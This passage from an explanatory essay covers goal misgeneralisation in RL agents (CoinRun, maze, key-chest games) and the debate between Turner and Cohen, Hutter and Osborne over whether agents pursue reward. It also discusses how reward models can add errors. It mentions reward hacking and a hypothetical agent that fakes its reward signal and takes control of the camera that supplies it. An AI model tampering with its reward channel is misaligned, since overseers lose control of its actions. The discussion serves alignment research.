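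### CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a reward that is correct and easy to read does not show what the agent has learned to pursue. In the platform game CoinRun, a character jumps over obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, and the agent earns its reward for collecting it. The game generates a new level each time but always puts the coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach.

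This differs from reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat earned a high training reward by doing something its designers did not want, whereas the CoinRun agent gave up reward by ignoring the coin. The rule for the original levels already rewarded the right thing, so changing it would not obviously have helped. The agent had no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, because in those levels reaching one always meant reaching the other.

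In one maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still often went to that corner. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected many more than they could use.

The CoinRun agent may not have a goal at all. "Reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" describe nearly the same behaviour, and the second could be just a habit. Moving the coin shows that the agent does not reliably seek it, but does not show which of these two descriptions is correct. More varied levels would help with both questions. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

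### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gave a general reason to expect such results in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that an agent trained to maximise reward will not necessarily want reward. People often assume that it will, which he says confuses what the training algorithm does with what the trained network pursues.

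In many algorithms, the policy never receives the reward as an input. In REINFORCE, which trained the Bleeding Edge agent, the reward only determines how strongly an update reinforces the actions the agent has just taken. Suppose one CoinRun agent runs right because it recognises the coin, and another runs right whether or not a coin is there. If they take the same actions and earn the same 10 points, the algorithm reinforces both. To end up pursuing reward itself, an agent would have to represent reward, and that representation would have to influence actions that training then reinforced. Turner thinks this is possible but should not be the default assumption.

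On this view, a coded reward helps explain how an agent came to behave as it does, along with the levels, the starting policy and the actions it happened to try, but it does not describe the agent's aims. The agents in Pokémon Red that kept getting hurt and healing need not have had any notion of reward, since training had strengthened a routine that happened to earn it.

An agent that has explored thoroughly and trained for long enough will behave much like a reward maximiser in its training levels, whatever its network represents. The training reward is then a good guide to behaviour in those levels, and reading the code for loopholes is worthwhile. This reasoning does not cover new levels, where the CoinRun agents failed even though they were already good at earning reward in training.

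A second reply is that some agents do use reward to choose their actions. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari games, searches for a good move by predicting the rewards and later values that would follow from possible moves, though these predictions can be wrong in a new level. Dreamer 4 falls in between, because its policy is trained on predicted rewards but acts in the game without using them.

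In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) take the opposite view to Turner. They imagine an agent that receives its reward through a camera pointed at a number on a screen. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward depends on what the number is supposed to measure, and that it depends on what the camera sees. An advanced agent that plans to get as much reward as possible would have a reason to test the second hypothesis, perhaps by putting a higher number on paper in front of the camera. If that worked, it would have a reason to take control of the camera.

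The main disagreement is over the starting assumption. Cohen and colleagues ask what an agent would do if it planned to maximise future reward, while Turner doubts that ordinary training produces such an agent. The CoinRun results support Turner to the extent that those agents pursued something other than their reward, but the results are weak evidence about more capable agents, because a small network trained on one platform game had little opportunity to learn what a reward is.

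### Does a reward model narrow the gap or add another?

With a coded reward, the intended goal can get lost when the programmer writes the rules and again when the policy learns from them. A reward model replaces the rule-writing with two steps, in which people judge the play and a network learns their judgements. The policy still has to learn from the network's rewards.

Training a reward model on human feedback can be worthwhile when the rules would be hard to write, as with the open-ended requests in the Playhouse. The rule for collecting a coin is already correct, so a reward model can only add errors.

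A reward model trained on CoinRun would have the same problem as the policy. If every good clip ended with the agent touching a coin at the far right, the network could learn to reward the coin, the end of the level, or both. Suppose it learned to reward the end of the level, and the designers then trained the agent further on levels with the coin elsewhere. A coded reward would correct the agent, because it would still reward only touching the coin. The reward model would strengthen the mistake until people labelled clips from the new levels.

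Good behaviour does not show that the reward model is right, either. McKinney and colleagues found that an agent trained alongside a reward model could play well even when that model failed to train a new agent. Gleave and colleagues got a similar result in a maze. Policies trained alongside rewards learned from demonstrations had returns of about −5, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished rewards got −27 and −31. The original policies had learned something closer to the intended goal than the finished rewards described.

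A policy cloned from human players may also keep their aims when it is later trained on a reward that ignores those aims, particularly if a KL term holds it close to the recorded play. The recordings might reveal this, but neither the reward code nor the preference labels would.

To find out what an agent has learned, designers have to separate things that always occurred together in training, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. A correct hand-coded reward can score thousands of these tests automatically. If designers have only a reward model, people have to judge at least some of the test episodes themselves, because the reward model may have learned the same mistake as the agent.
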